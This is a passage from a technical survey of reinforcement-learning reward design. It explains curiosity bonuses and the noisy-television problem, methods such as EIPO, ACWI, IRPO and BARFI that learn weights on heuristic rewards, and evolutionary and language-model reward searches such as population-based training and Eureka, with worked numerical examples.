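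A worse problem, known as the noisy-television problem, arises when novelty never runs out. Suppose one room contains a television whose 100 pixels each turn black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, so an agent that predicts pixels directly gets a bonus of ½ × 100 × 0.25, or 12.5, on every step forever. The bonus everywhere else shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, so the agent ends up in front of the television. Basing the bonus on counts of exact pictures would not help, because the screen can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures and would almost never repeat one.

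ICM has a partial defence because it trains its features to identify which action the agent has just taken, and a screen that changes regardless of what the agent does doesn't help with that. But if one of the agent's actions changes the channel, the features may have to encode information about the screen.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) measured a milder version of the problem in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. Their agent moved around a small map where a spot near the top gave a reward of 1 per step. A corridor at the bottom contained dots that had no value but moved to new random positions at the start of every episode, so their arrangements stayed unfamiliar. Over five runs, an agent with the RND bonus did worse than an agent with no bonus because it went to the dots.

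A curiosity bonus can also hurt performance when the reward is easy to find. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with and without the RND bonus, running each method at least five times per game. A run with the bonus beat a run without it with probability 0.49 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but hurt in James Bond.

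### Searching for the curiosity rule

A designer can use an outer loop to find a bonus instead of choosing one by hand. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet and colleagues built candidate rules as short programs from components such as neural networks and memory buffers. An inner loop trained agents with each rule, and the outer loop kept the rules that led to good results. The best programs matched or beat published hand-designed bonuses in settings including an image-based grid, Acrobot and a simulated ant.

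The outer loop can't learn to distinguish good exploration from bad on the single hard task, so it learns this from other environments, as with the lifetime rewards in Empty Rooms. A program built from general components is more likely to transfer to a new environment than a reward network designed for one particular grid. The program will still explore badly if the new task needs a kind of exploration that the search never tested.

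### A bonus that may not cost task reward

Chen and colleagues kept the hand-designed bonus but limited the harm it can do. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), requires the agent with the bonus to earn as much extrinsic return as the best agent without it. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies side by side. An extrinsic policy maximises the task reward alone. A mixed policy maximises

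(1 + w) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

and the weight w changes according to

w ← w − β [ Jₑₓ(mixed) − Jₑₓ(extrinsic) ]

where Jₑₓ is a policy's extrinsic return and β is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less than the extrinsic one, w rises and the bonus counts for less. If it earns more, w falls and the bonus counts for more. The policies take turns at acting, and EIPO uses the experience of whichever one is acting to estimate the return of the other. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly.

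On the map with the dots, EIPO did better than both the RND agent and the agent without a bonus. The weight w fell for about the first 500,000 frames, while the agent was still searching, and rose after about a million, once it was collecting the reward. Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training without a bonus. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for the RND bonus on each of a few games, and no weight did consistently well. They suggest that the right amount of curiosity changes during training.

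In the games where RND already beat training without a bonus, EIPO's average score relative to plain PPO was 436, compared with 427 for the version of RND it builds on. EIPO's confidence interval ran from 109 to 875, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement. EIPO mainly recovers the performance that the curiosity bonus loses in easier games.

Until one of the policies finds a reward, both earn zero, so the constraint is satisfied and the bonus can keep driving the search. This is a sensible default, but EIPO cannot correct a bad bonus before the first reward is found. On the map, the agent without a bonus usually found the reward, which gave EIPO a return to compare against. If a noisy television stood in front of a reward that neither policy had reached, the constraint would allow the agent to watch the television indefinitely. Chen and colleagues also found less consistent gains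 when they replaced RND with ICM, and they acknowledge that the quality of the bonus limits what EIPO can achieve.

### Bonuses weighted by the returns that follow them

EIPO uses one weight for the whole task. Nguyen and Nguyen's method, ACWI, learns a separate weight β(s) for each state, so that curiosity can count for more while the agent is looking for a key than after it has opened the door. The agent learns from

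extrinsic reward + 0.001 × β(s) × curiosity

The curiosity term is the ICM bonus, rescaled within each batch, with below-average values set to zero. A small network computes its weight, β(s), which lies between 0.1 and 2. Training makes the weighted bonus correlate as strongly as possible with the discounted extrinsic return from the same moment onwards, while a penalty pulls β(s) towards 1. This takes less computation than a meta-gradient because it does not differentiate through the policy's updates.

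Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI on five tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid environments, with five runs per method. They compared it with PPO alone and with PPO plus ICM at five fixed weights. They report faster early learning and less variation between runs on the four tasks with doors, keys or boxes. They examined the weight β(s) in two of these four tasks, and in both it fell towards its minimum by the end of training, as it should when the agent no longer needs to explore.

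ACWI showed no clear advantage on the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal square. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the return was zero in most episodes, so the correlation signal collapsed and the penalty kept β(s) close to 1. If every return in a batch is zero, the bonus has no variation to correlate with. ACWI then behaves like ICM with a fixed weight, and the agent still learned the task.

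The rarity of reward is probably not the whole explanation. All five tasks give reward only for success, and an agent that must find keys and open doors in the right order should succeed by accident less often than one in an empty room. Nguyen and Nguyen also point out that the empty room lacks structure linking exploration to success. If curiosity is equally useful everywhere in the room, a state-dependent weight has nothing to learn.

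Relying on correlation can also cause problems when the agent does receive extrinsic rewards, because ACWI raises the weight in states where surprise precedes a high return, whether or not the surprise caused it. A flickering lamp beside the goal could get a high weight just because the agent passes it on the way. ACWI relies on ICM to direct exploration and can only adjust that direction once some episodes have succeeded.

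### Fixed intrinsic rewards as directions for search

Cho and Tran's method, Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO), starts from a set of fixed intrinsic rewards and never adds them to the extrinsic one. It keeps a base policy and repeats four steps:

1. Make one copy of the base policy for each intrinsic reward.
2. Train each copy for five updates on its own intrinsic reward alone.
3. Run the copies, and estimate how a change in each would affect its extrinsic return.
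4. Carry those gradients back through the five updates to the base policy, give more weight to the copies with higher extrinsic returns, and change the base policy accordingly.

Step 4 uses the same chain rule as a meta-gradient, but it changes the base policy and keeps the intrinsic rewards fixed. In this respect, IRPO is closer to MAML than to LIRPG. The base policy doesn't have to be good itself, as long as five updates turn it into a good policy.

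Suppose a policy has one parameter x, the extrinsic return is highest at x = 0, and an intrinsic reward is highest at x = −2. If each update moves x a tenth of the remaining distance to −2, five updates leave 59 per cent of the original distance. IRPO would then move the base policy to about x = 1.39, which is 3.39 from −2, because five updates from there reduce the distance to 2 and so end at x = 0. The designer finally uses the updated copy, not the base policy.

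Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine tasks, mostly mazes, with ten runs each. It reached the highest final performance on seven, and one or two other methods matched it on the other two. On FetchReach, a task with a robot arm, a hierarchical agent with the same intrinsic rewards learned nothing. That agent could only choose among policies it had trained in advance, while IRPO adjusts every action. The comparison includes the experience needed to construct the intrinsic rewards. Several simpler methods learned faster than IRPO on some tasks, though often with lower final performance, so an ordinary agent could find the rewards in those tasks.

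Cho and Tran supply the missing knowledge through intrinsic rewards derived from how an environment's states connect. Each reward draws the agent towards a different distant region. This suits a maze, where getting far from the start is usually progress. They leave tasks such as handling objects with a robot hand to future work.

IRPO still needs at least one of its copies to reach the extrinsic reward. If none does, every extrinsic return is zero, the base policy does not change, and the next copies start from the same policy and go in the same directions. With two updates per copy instead of five, the agents explored too little and performed poorly in the end. Ten updates required more experience than five but did not improve final performance.

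Cho and Tran also replaced the constructed rewards with the outputs of an untrained neural network. Performance fell in one maze but stayed about the same in another, although it varied more between runs. In the second maze, much of the benefit seems to come from pursuing several fixed directions for a few updates each, even when the directions are arbitrary.

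## Learning how far to trust a designer's heuristic reward

A curiosity bonus and IRPO's arbitrary directions use no knowledge of the task, but designers usually have some. For example, they may know that pushing a cart in the direction its pole is leaning will steady the pole. They can write this down as a heuristic reward, but they may get its size or sign wrong, or overlook places where it doesn't apply. Adding the heuristic to the extrinsic reward trains the agent on these errors too, while learning an intrinsic reward from scratch leaves the designer's knowledge unused. Several researchers have tried a compromise in which the designer supplies the heuristic and an outer loop uses the extrinsic return to adjust how much of it the agent learns from.

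### A weight for every state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

r(s, a) + z(s, a; φ) f(s, a)

Here r is the extrinsic reward, f is the heuristic, and z is a small neural network with parameters φ that outputs a weight for each state and action. A weight of 1 uses the heuristic as written, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. This gives a two-level problem:

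Outer: choose φ to maximise J(φ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] when the agent follows the policy with parameters θ∗

Inner: θ∗ maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + z(sₜ, aₜ; φ) f(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Hu and colleagues prove that the outer gradient is

∇J(φ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where both gradients are with respect to φ, and Q is the expected extrinsic return after taking action a in state s. This looks like an ordinary policy gradient, but φ affects the policy only through training, so there is no direct way to compute ∇ log π. They try three approximations. Explicit mapping feeds the weights into the policy network as extra inputs, which makes the policy depend on them directly. Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update only, as LIRPG does, with zf as the intrinsic reward. Incremental meta-gradient learning keeps a running derivative of θ with respect to φ and carries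 it through every update, but this requires second derivatives of the policy. For a simulated humanoid, Hu and colleagues had to drop the second-derivative term and shrink the policy network.

A flexible enough weight z can turn the heuristic f into any reward wherever f is nonzero. For example, where f is 0.1 and the most useful added reward would be −0.3, a weight of −3 produces it. Where f is zero, the weight has no effect. If f is nonzero everywhere, it therefore doesn't restrict the outer loop, and the designer's knowledge helps mainly by giving the search a starting point.

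### Harmful and random heuristics

The main tests used cart-pole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The extrinsic reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful heuristic added a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction the pole was leaning. When the agent could only push left or right, PPO kept the pole up for about 170 steps without the heuristic and almost 200 with it, whether or not the agent learned weights for the heuristic. When the agent could also choose the force, the heuristic's average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental version.

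Hu and colleagues then replaced this heuristic with a harmful one that penalized the agent 0.1 for steadying the pole. Agents that added it to the extrinsic reward did badly throughout training. When the agent could choose how hard to push, explicit mapping recovered to about 130 steps, and both meta-gradient methods came close to the 180 that PPO achieved with no heuristic. When it had only two pushes to choose from, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO alone.

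The learned weights became negative, so the outer loop reversed the harmful heuristic instead of switching it off. The outer loop doesn't treat zero as a special value, so if a weight of −0.5 gives a higher extrinsic return than a weight of 0, the gradient moves the weight past zero. Reversal was unusually easy here because the harmful heuristic was in effect the helpful one with its sign changed. New agents that started with the finished weights learned faster than the first agents and ended with better policies than PPO alone. For both heuristics, learning was faster with a single weight for all states than with state-dependent weights.

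Random heuristic rewards are a harder test because they contain no useful advice. With rewards drawn between −1 and 1, the best method reached about 170 steps when the agent could choose any force, and all three methods reached about 150 when it could choose only between two pushes. These results were better than adding the random rewards unweighted, but worse than PPO without any heuristic. Hu and colleagues report the scores but not the weights for this test, so it is unclear how close the outer loop came to setting the weights to zero.

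They also made the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher in the harmful and random tests than in the helpful one, so that the weights would move quickly away from 1. A designer who doesn't know whether a heuristic is harmful can't choose the learning rate this way.

In a further test, the heuristic was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. The state-dependent weights did best, and the single weight lost its advantage. On five simulated robots, the heuristic discouraged large torques, though moving well can require them. In the Hopper task, both meta-gradient methods scored far higher than the alternatives. Their agents used less torque at first and then more, which suggests that the outer loop relied on the heuristic until doing so hurt extrinsic returns.

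### A hall and an alcove

Suppose a robot must make two choices to reach its dock. In the hall, it should move towards the dock, which takes it into an alcove. A wall there blocks the direct route, so it should then move away and go round. A wrong choice ends the episode, and reaching the dock earns an extrinsic reward of 1. The designer's heuristic gives a reward of 2 for any move towards the dock. This favours the right choice in the hall but the wrong one in the alcove, where moving towards the dock earns 2 and going round earns only 1.

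Let z₁ be the weight in the hall and z₂ the weight in the alcove, both starting at 1. The robot learns by exact policy gradient, without discounting and with a step size of 1, and initially makes each choice correctly half the time. One policy update raises its chance of choosing correctly in the hall from 0.50 to 0.71 and lowers its chance in the alcove from 0.50 to 0.47. The meta-gradients are then

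for z₁: 0.097 × 0.5 ≈ 0.049

for z₂: 0.097 × 0.25 − 0.176 × 0.25 ≈ −0.020

In each product, the first number is the effect of a logit on the extrinsic return, and the second is the effect of the weight on that logit. z₂ has two products because a reward in the alcove also encourages the robot to go there, which is useful. The outer loop therefore strengthens the heuristic in the hall and weakens it in the alcove. Once z₂ falls below 0.5, the way round is worth more to the robot than the dead end. If z₂ became negative, the heuristic would help in the alcove by penalising the dead end.

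If one weight covered both places, its meta-gradient would be the sum of the two, about 0.029, so the outer loop would start by strengthening the heuristic everywhere, including where it is wrong.

### Learning the discount factor as well

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop adjust more than the weight on the heuristic. In their method, BARFI, the agent learns from

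φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a)

where φ₁ is a freely learned intrinsic reward, and φ₂ and φ₃ are weights on the extrinsic and heuristic rewards. The outer loop also learns the agent's discount factor γ′, and maximises

J − λγ′

where J is the extrinsic return of the trained policy, and λ sets the size of a penalty on high discount factors.

The penalty is there because several blends may lead to equally good policies, including one that ignores the heuristic and leaves the agent with a sparse reward. Penalising sparse rewards directly wouldn't solve this, because a reward of −1 on every step before the goal is dense but doesn't show which way to go. An agent with a low discount factor gives most weight to immediate rewards, so if it still achieves a high extrinsic return, its reward must identify good actions almost at once. In the twenty-step corridor, for example, an agent with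 a discount factor of zero could learn from a reward of 0.05 for every correct step but not from a reward of 1 at the far end.

If λ is too large, however, the outer loop will lower the discount factor even when this makes the policy worse. Gupta and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 16 and chose different ones for different tasks.

### Differentiating the end point of training

Meta-gradient learning looks at the effect of a weight on one policy update. BARFI instead estimates its effect on the policy that training eventually reaches. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the expected policy update. When the inner loop has converged, this update is zero:

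Δ(θ(φ), φ) = 0

If φ changes slightly, θ must move just enough to keep the update at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to φ gives

∂Δ/∂φ + (∂Δ/∂θ)(dθ/dφ) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

This technique, implicit differentiation, needs only the final policy and not a record of every update.

Suppose the policy has one parameter and its update is Δ = φ − 2θ. The reward pushes θ up by φ, and a penalty on large parameters pulls it back by 2θ. Training ends at θ = φ/2, so the correct derivative of θ with respect to φ is 0.5, and the formula gives the same value, −(−2)⁻¹ × 1 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation through one update gives 0.1, and through five updates 0.336.

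For a neural network, ∂Δ/∂θ is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is usually too large to invert. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series. In the one-parameter example, the series is

1/2 = 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …)

Their experiments stopped at the fifth power, which here would give 0.369. The approximation therefore brings back some of the short-horizon error that implicit differentiation was meant to remove.

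The inner loop doesn't fully converge either. In the experiments, it made 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, each time starting from the previous policy and reusing stored episodes. Gupta and colleagues argue that a nearly converged policy causes only a limited error. They also had to make the trained policy change gradually with the reward, as the softmax does in PGRD. To do this, they penalised large policy parameters, and they suggest rewarding some randomness in the policy as an alternative.

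### Results with good and misleading heuristics

The main comparison used a version of cart-pole with up to 500 steps, and mountain car, in which a car must reach the top of a hill for a reward of 1. The table gives average extrinsic performance:

| Task and what the heuristic rewards | BARFI | Heuristic simply added | Heuristic used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, actions of a good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
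| Cart-pole, the opposite actions | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500 |
| Mountain car, actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mountain car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every row. With the good cart-pole heuristic, it scored about 12 steps less than simple addition, which is a small loss since BARFI also protects against a bad heuristic.

The cart-pole results for potentials are consistent with the shaping theorem, despite looking paradoxical, because the theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The cart-pole heuristics also depend on the action, and Gupta and colleagues used the difference γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a). Added up over an episode, these differences cancel except for −f(s, a) for the first action. The good heuristic rates the controller's action at 5 and the other action at −1, so the agent loses 5 for following the advice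 and gains 1 for ignoring it. The same sign reversal makes the bad heuristic favor the right action.

Speed depends only on the state, so the theorem does apply in the last row, but the agent still failed. Gupta and colleagues prove that such a potential does not change the expected policy gradient. It lowers the return from each state by that state's potential, as a baseline would. A badly chosen potential can also make the gradient estimates noisier.

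In a gridworld, agents received 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering a central square. Agents that learned from the sum circled the central square, while BARFI learned to penalise entering it. In another gridworld, the heuristic encouraged agents to stay near the start, but correctly led them to the goal once they were closer to it. BARFI learned to cancel the misleading reward near the start, much as the outer loop would in the alcove. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary agents stopped learning when the torque penalty was four times larger than usual, but agents with a learned blend of rewards continued to improve.

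All these experiments together took about 15 CPU-years. The tasks are small, so applying the method to a large one could be expensive.

### Matching the direction of learning

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) ask the designer only for a list of events that might matter, such as eating or picking up a weapon. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, which is a weighted count of these events. The outer loop learns the weights, including their signs.

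The method compares two policy gradients at the current policy, gₑₓ for the extrinsic reward and gᵢₙ for the intrinsic reward. Wang and colleagues call these gradients motivations, and choose the event weights to maximise

gₑₓ · gᵢₙ − β‖gᵢₙ‖

The first term is large when both rewards would change the policy in the same direction. Its derivative is LIRPG's meta-gradient, except that the extrinsic gradient is evaluated before the policy update instead of after it. The second term penalises a large intrinsic gradient.

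On three small grids and two simulated robots, the method learned faster than PPO, LIRPG, an event-count bonus and potential-based shaping. In one grid, the extrinsic reward for eating an apple or poison arrived ten steps late, and the outer loop correctly learned a positive weight for apples and a negative one for poison. The robot results are less impressive because the agent still received a coarse version of the reward that the test was supposed to withhold. Wang and colleagues withheld the extrinsic reward until the end of each episode, but they defined the events as ranges of the original reward at each step, such as 1 to 1.5.

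They also claim that matching the gradients preserves the optimal policy. Their proof covers only one policy update, and gradients that match at one policy can conflict at the next. Suppose a policy has one parameter x, the extrinsic return is −(x − 1)² and the intrinsic return is −(x − 3)². At x = 0, both gradients are positive, so they match perfectly. If the intrinsic reward then stayed fixed, the agent would go past x = 1 and stop at x = 3, where the extrinsic return is −4, compared with −1 at the start. The outer loop can change the weights during training when the gradients begin to conflict, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy is optimal.

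### What each method guarantees

Bahrpeyma places the methods of Hu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues in a family called bi-level and meta-optimised shaping, one of twelve families in the survey. The survey also distinguishes rewards that vary between states from rewards whose parameters change during training. A fixed potential varies only between states, while learned weights can do both, so the classical guarantee does not cover them. The proofs establish the following:

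| Method | What holds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | The optimal policies stay the same, however bad the heuristic | Whether the agent learns faster or slower |
| Hu and colleagues | The formula for the exact outer gradient, if the policy varies smoothly with the weights | Whether the approximations lead to good weights |
| Gupta and colleagues | The derivative of the trained policy, if training converges and the matrix has an inverse | Whether the search finds a good blend |
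| Wang and colleagues | Approximate agreement with the meta-gradient for one small update | Whether the final policy is good for the task |

None of the learned methods guarantees an optimal policy, or even one as good as the agent would learn without the heuristic. In the method of Hu and colleagues, the best possible weights have the same guarantee as an optimal reward. They can't do worse than ignoring the heuristic, as long as the weights can be zero everywhere, but a noisy search may not find them. BARFI's discount penalty weakens the guarantee further, because the outer loop no longer maximises extrinsic return alone. The guarantee doesn't apply to the agents of Wang and colleagues, which never learn directly from the extrinsic reward.

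Gupta and colleagues also prove that some learned reward could correct certain biases in policy-gradient updates, such as those caused by reusing old episodes. However, the reward in their proof contains the current policy's action values, so it is correct for only that policy, and finding it could be as hard as solving the original task.

In the harmful cart-pole test, Hu and colleagues also tried a method that converts the heuristic into a changing potential, and it performed poorly throughout. A fixed potential still makes sense when the designer can train for a long time and mainly wants to avoid changing the goal. Learned weights are more attractive when the heuristic is of uncertain quality and extrinsic returns are frequent enough to test it. The designer still has to choose how quickly the weights change, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between that speed and the learner's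 stability as unresolved.

### When there are no returns to test the heuristic

The reward in Hu and colleagues' cart-pole tests is sparse but informative. An untrained agent soon drops the pole and receives −1, so the outer loop can begin comparing returns almost immediately. In a task where every return is zero, the returns provide no evidence about whether the heuristic is good or bad.

Suppose the robot has to make another 20 correct choices after leaving the alcove, any mistake ends the episode, and the heuristic gives no reward for those choices. Until the robot reaches the dock, the weights stay at 1 and it learns only from the heuristic. After ten policy updates, its chance of choosing the way round the wall has fallen from 50 to about 7 per cent. The heuristic has therefore made the robot less likely to reach the dock and get the reward that could correct the weights.

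BARFI would have the same trouble, since it begins by training on the unweighted sum of the extrinsic and heuristic rewards. With no extrinsic returns, only the discount factor penalty in its outer objective would still have a gradient, so the outer loop would make the agent more short-sighted without learning anything about the heuristic. In Wang and colleagues' objective, only the penalty on the intrinsic gradient would remain, and it would weaken good and bad event rewards alike. They also describe a version of this penalty that pulls the event weights back to their starting values, so the agent would keep following the initial guess.

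## Searching for reward functions with evolution and language models

Some outer loops search for a reward without computing gradients. They train an agent on each of several candidate rewards, keep the rewards whose agents score highest on the extrinsic objective, and use an evolutionary algorithm or a language model to build new candidates from them. The exhaustive searches of 2009 instead tested a fixed list of candidates.

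### Rewards as programs

Genetic programming searches over short programs by changing them at random, swapping parts between them, testing the results and discarding the worst. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) applied this method to reward functions. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, a program might return −0.05 if the agent is thirsty and −0.01 otherwise. A mutation could change one of the numbers or test the agent's position instead of its thirst.

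Singh and colleagues had to choose hunger and thirst as the relevant features in advance. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the search to find the relevant features itself. His programs could use the whole state of the environment, and his search system, PushGP, could in principle produce any computable function. But most programs are useless as rewards, and random mutation doesn't use existing knowledge about the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, notes that flexible program search needed many evaluations.

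### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) searched over far simpler rewards in a far harder environment. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, in teams of two. A team scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to its own base, and tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

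The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Each agent had its own table with one reward per event, and it learned from those rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers made the starting rewards positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it, and drew their sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

The training system then used wins and losses to select reward tables. Thirty agents trained together, playing with and against each other on randomly generated maps. Periodically, the system estimated an agent's chance of beating another from the population. If the estimate was too low, the agent copied the other's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. After such a change, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

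This procedure, population-based training, never restarts an agent from scratch, so the search takes thirty training runs instead of one for every table tried. Each agent played about 450,000 games, which would take more than four years in real time.

Copying the policy along with the table makes it harder to judge the table. A mediocre table can spread because it was copied with a good policy, and a table that would improve results only after much more training may disappear before then. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that their outer search is greedy. The search also couldn't correct a reward with the wrong sign, since changing a negative number by 20 per cent leaves it negative.

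The tables did change in sensible ways. Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a flag roughly doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base.

One comparison comes close to isolating the benefit of the evolved rewards. Both groups of agents trained in populations and evolved their learning settings, but one group learned from the game's own points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up. In a test without opponents on unfamiliar maps, pairs trained on the game's points captured 14 flags per match, about 40 per cent fewer than the 23 captured by pairs with evolved rewards. A network that worked on two timescales raised the second figure to 37. The test measured how well agents fetched flags, not whether they won matches.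 The game's points ignore seven of the 13 events, so some of the gain may have come from rewarding more events. None of the ablations tested a fixed table of rewards that covered all 13.

Two agents trained with the full system captured an average of 16 more flags per game than the two human players they faced.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced random mutation with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues. The search has five steps:

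1. The researchers give GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. They leave out any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns a total reward and the separate components that make it up.
3. The system trains one agent on each working function with PPO and measures its score on the task.
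4. The system picks the function with the best score and lists how each component and the task score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that function, the list and some general advice, such as to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It writes 16 new functions, and the process returns to step 3.

Ma and colleagues call the feedback in steps 4 and 5 *reward reflection*. When they gave GPT-4 only the task score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. GPT-4 can tell from a single score that a reward failed, but it has a clue about what to fix if it also sees that one component of the reward never changed during training.

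In one example from the paper, a robot hand has to turn an object. GPT-4's first reward function added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded the hand for staying away. A later version replaced this term with one that increases as the fingers get closer, and another version added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, with five rounds each time, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. They then trained five new agents on the final reward, which guards against reporting a lucky score from the search. One search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

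The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The abstract reports that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, or 24 of 29. The results section reports that Eureka did better *or equally well* on the same number, so the 83 per cent probably includes ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent, on a scale where 0 is training on the task score alone and 1 is training on the human reward, with each task capped at 3.

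The comparison was biased in both directions. Other researchers had tuned the PPO settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka had 400 attempts to improve the score used in the comparison, and nobody knows how many attempts the human designers made. Still, Eureka was the first of these searches to produce competitive rewards for many different robots without a hand-made list of features or events.

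### Later methods on equal budgets

Most successors keep Eureka's loop and change how it chooses or revises candidates. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges earlier rewards in a tree and selects which branch to develop. REvolve keeps several separate populations and combines rewards within each. *R^2E* (2026) criticises Eureka and its successors for treating the language model as an undifferentiated sampler, and gives parallel copies of the model different roles.

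Such papers are hard to compare because they use different language models, tasks and budgets. *MLREF* (2026), whose method reuses parts of reward programs, gives Eureka and RF-Agent 80 training runs each. It runs its own method three times per task and keeps the best reward, which favours that method unless the others also get three attempts.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds published methods in a shared framework, BIRD, and compares six of them on up to 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 agents, except with CARD, which trained four. REvolve was the strongest method on three of the four groups of tasks. Beyond that, no method was consistently better than another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of the training.

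The same researchers tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. One was to judge each reward by the agent at the point in training when it scored highest on that reward, instead of by the final agent. Another was to summarise the feedback to the language model. With 30 choices and 95 per cent intervals, nearly one would be expected to look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be a false positive.

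They then built two new methods from simple choices. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks, and the last one, ERA-U, beat its starting point by 0.21 in success rate (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.32). This gain is probably too high because they measured it on the same tasks they used to choose the method. But across all 21 tasks, ERA-S, a variant of ERA-U, ranked first and ERA-U ranked second, and both kept their places when the researchers removed every task used in development.

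With a budget of 16 candidate reward functions, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten manipulation tasks whether it wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds of feedback. On three of the harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst. The researchers suggest that later rounds bring diminishing returns because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

### Search compared with gradients

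Neither Ma and colleagues nor the BIRD study tested a gradient method such as LIRPG on these tasks, so any comparison has to be based on how the methods work and the resources each one needs.

Gradient methods need much less computation for each change to the reward. LIRPG adjusts its reward network after every policy update in a single training run, while Eureka trains a new agent for each candidate. In the BIRD study, a search on the humanoid tasks took about 24 hours on one H200 graphics processor, or 36 minutes per candidate. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this training by having a language model rewrite the robot's controller after every trial, but acknowledges that peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Gradient methods can also need extra computation for tuning. Zheng and colleagues tried 24 settings of LIRPG for every Atari game.

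Eureka scores a reward by what the agent has learned after a full training run, which avoids the short-horizon bias of one-step meta-gradients. It doesn't differentiate through the learning algorithm, and it works with any learner and with rewards full of if-statements. But each run yields only a score and some statistics, whereas a gradient shows how to adjust every weight in a network. Blind mutation can tune 13 numbers with so little information, but it would make little progress on a million.

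A language model needs fewer trials because it begins with knowledge of the task. It can infer from the variable names that a hand must reach a door handle before pulling it. Genetic programming would have to find this by chance, and LIRPG starts with a random network. Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards on several tasks, and on all of them it outperformed both the human rewards and Eureka without them. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them.

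This knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. The BIRD researchers withheld the existing rewards from the language model, but they acknowledge that its training data may have included information about the tasks, which are public. This was less of a problem for Ma and colleagues, because their tasks were released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff.

Language models also write rewards that people can read. An engineer can find the fingertip term in Eureka's code and see that its sign is wrong, which is much harder to do with the weights of a reward network. But reading the code is not enough to predict what an agent will learn from it. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written ones, tending to be high where the expert's reward was low, yet agents trained on them did better on the task.

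### Which scores selected the rewards

A search needs a score to choose between candidates, and someone has to write that score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes this point about Eureka, whose feedback implicitly depends on performance measures defined in advance. If the score already rises as the agent gets closer to success, a person has done part of the work that the search is supposed to automate. The scores varied a great deal:

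| Tasks | Score used to select rewards | Does it rise before the agent succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Wins and losses | No |
| Eureka, six tasks such as running and hovering | Speed, distance, tracking error or time balanced | Yes |
| Eureka, opening a cabinet and two tasks with one hand | Success, or successes in a row | No |
| Eureka, 20 tasks with two hands | Success, with half credit possible in one task | No |
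| BIRD, ten manipulation tasks | Success | No |
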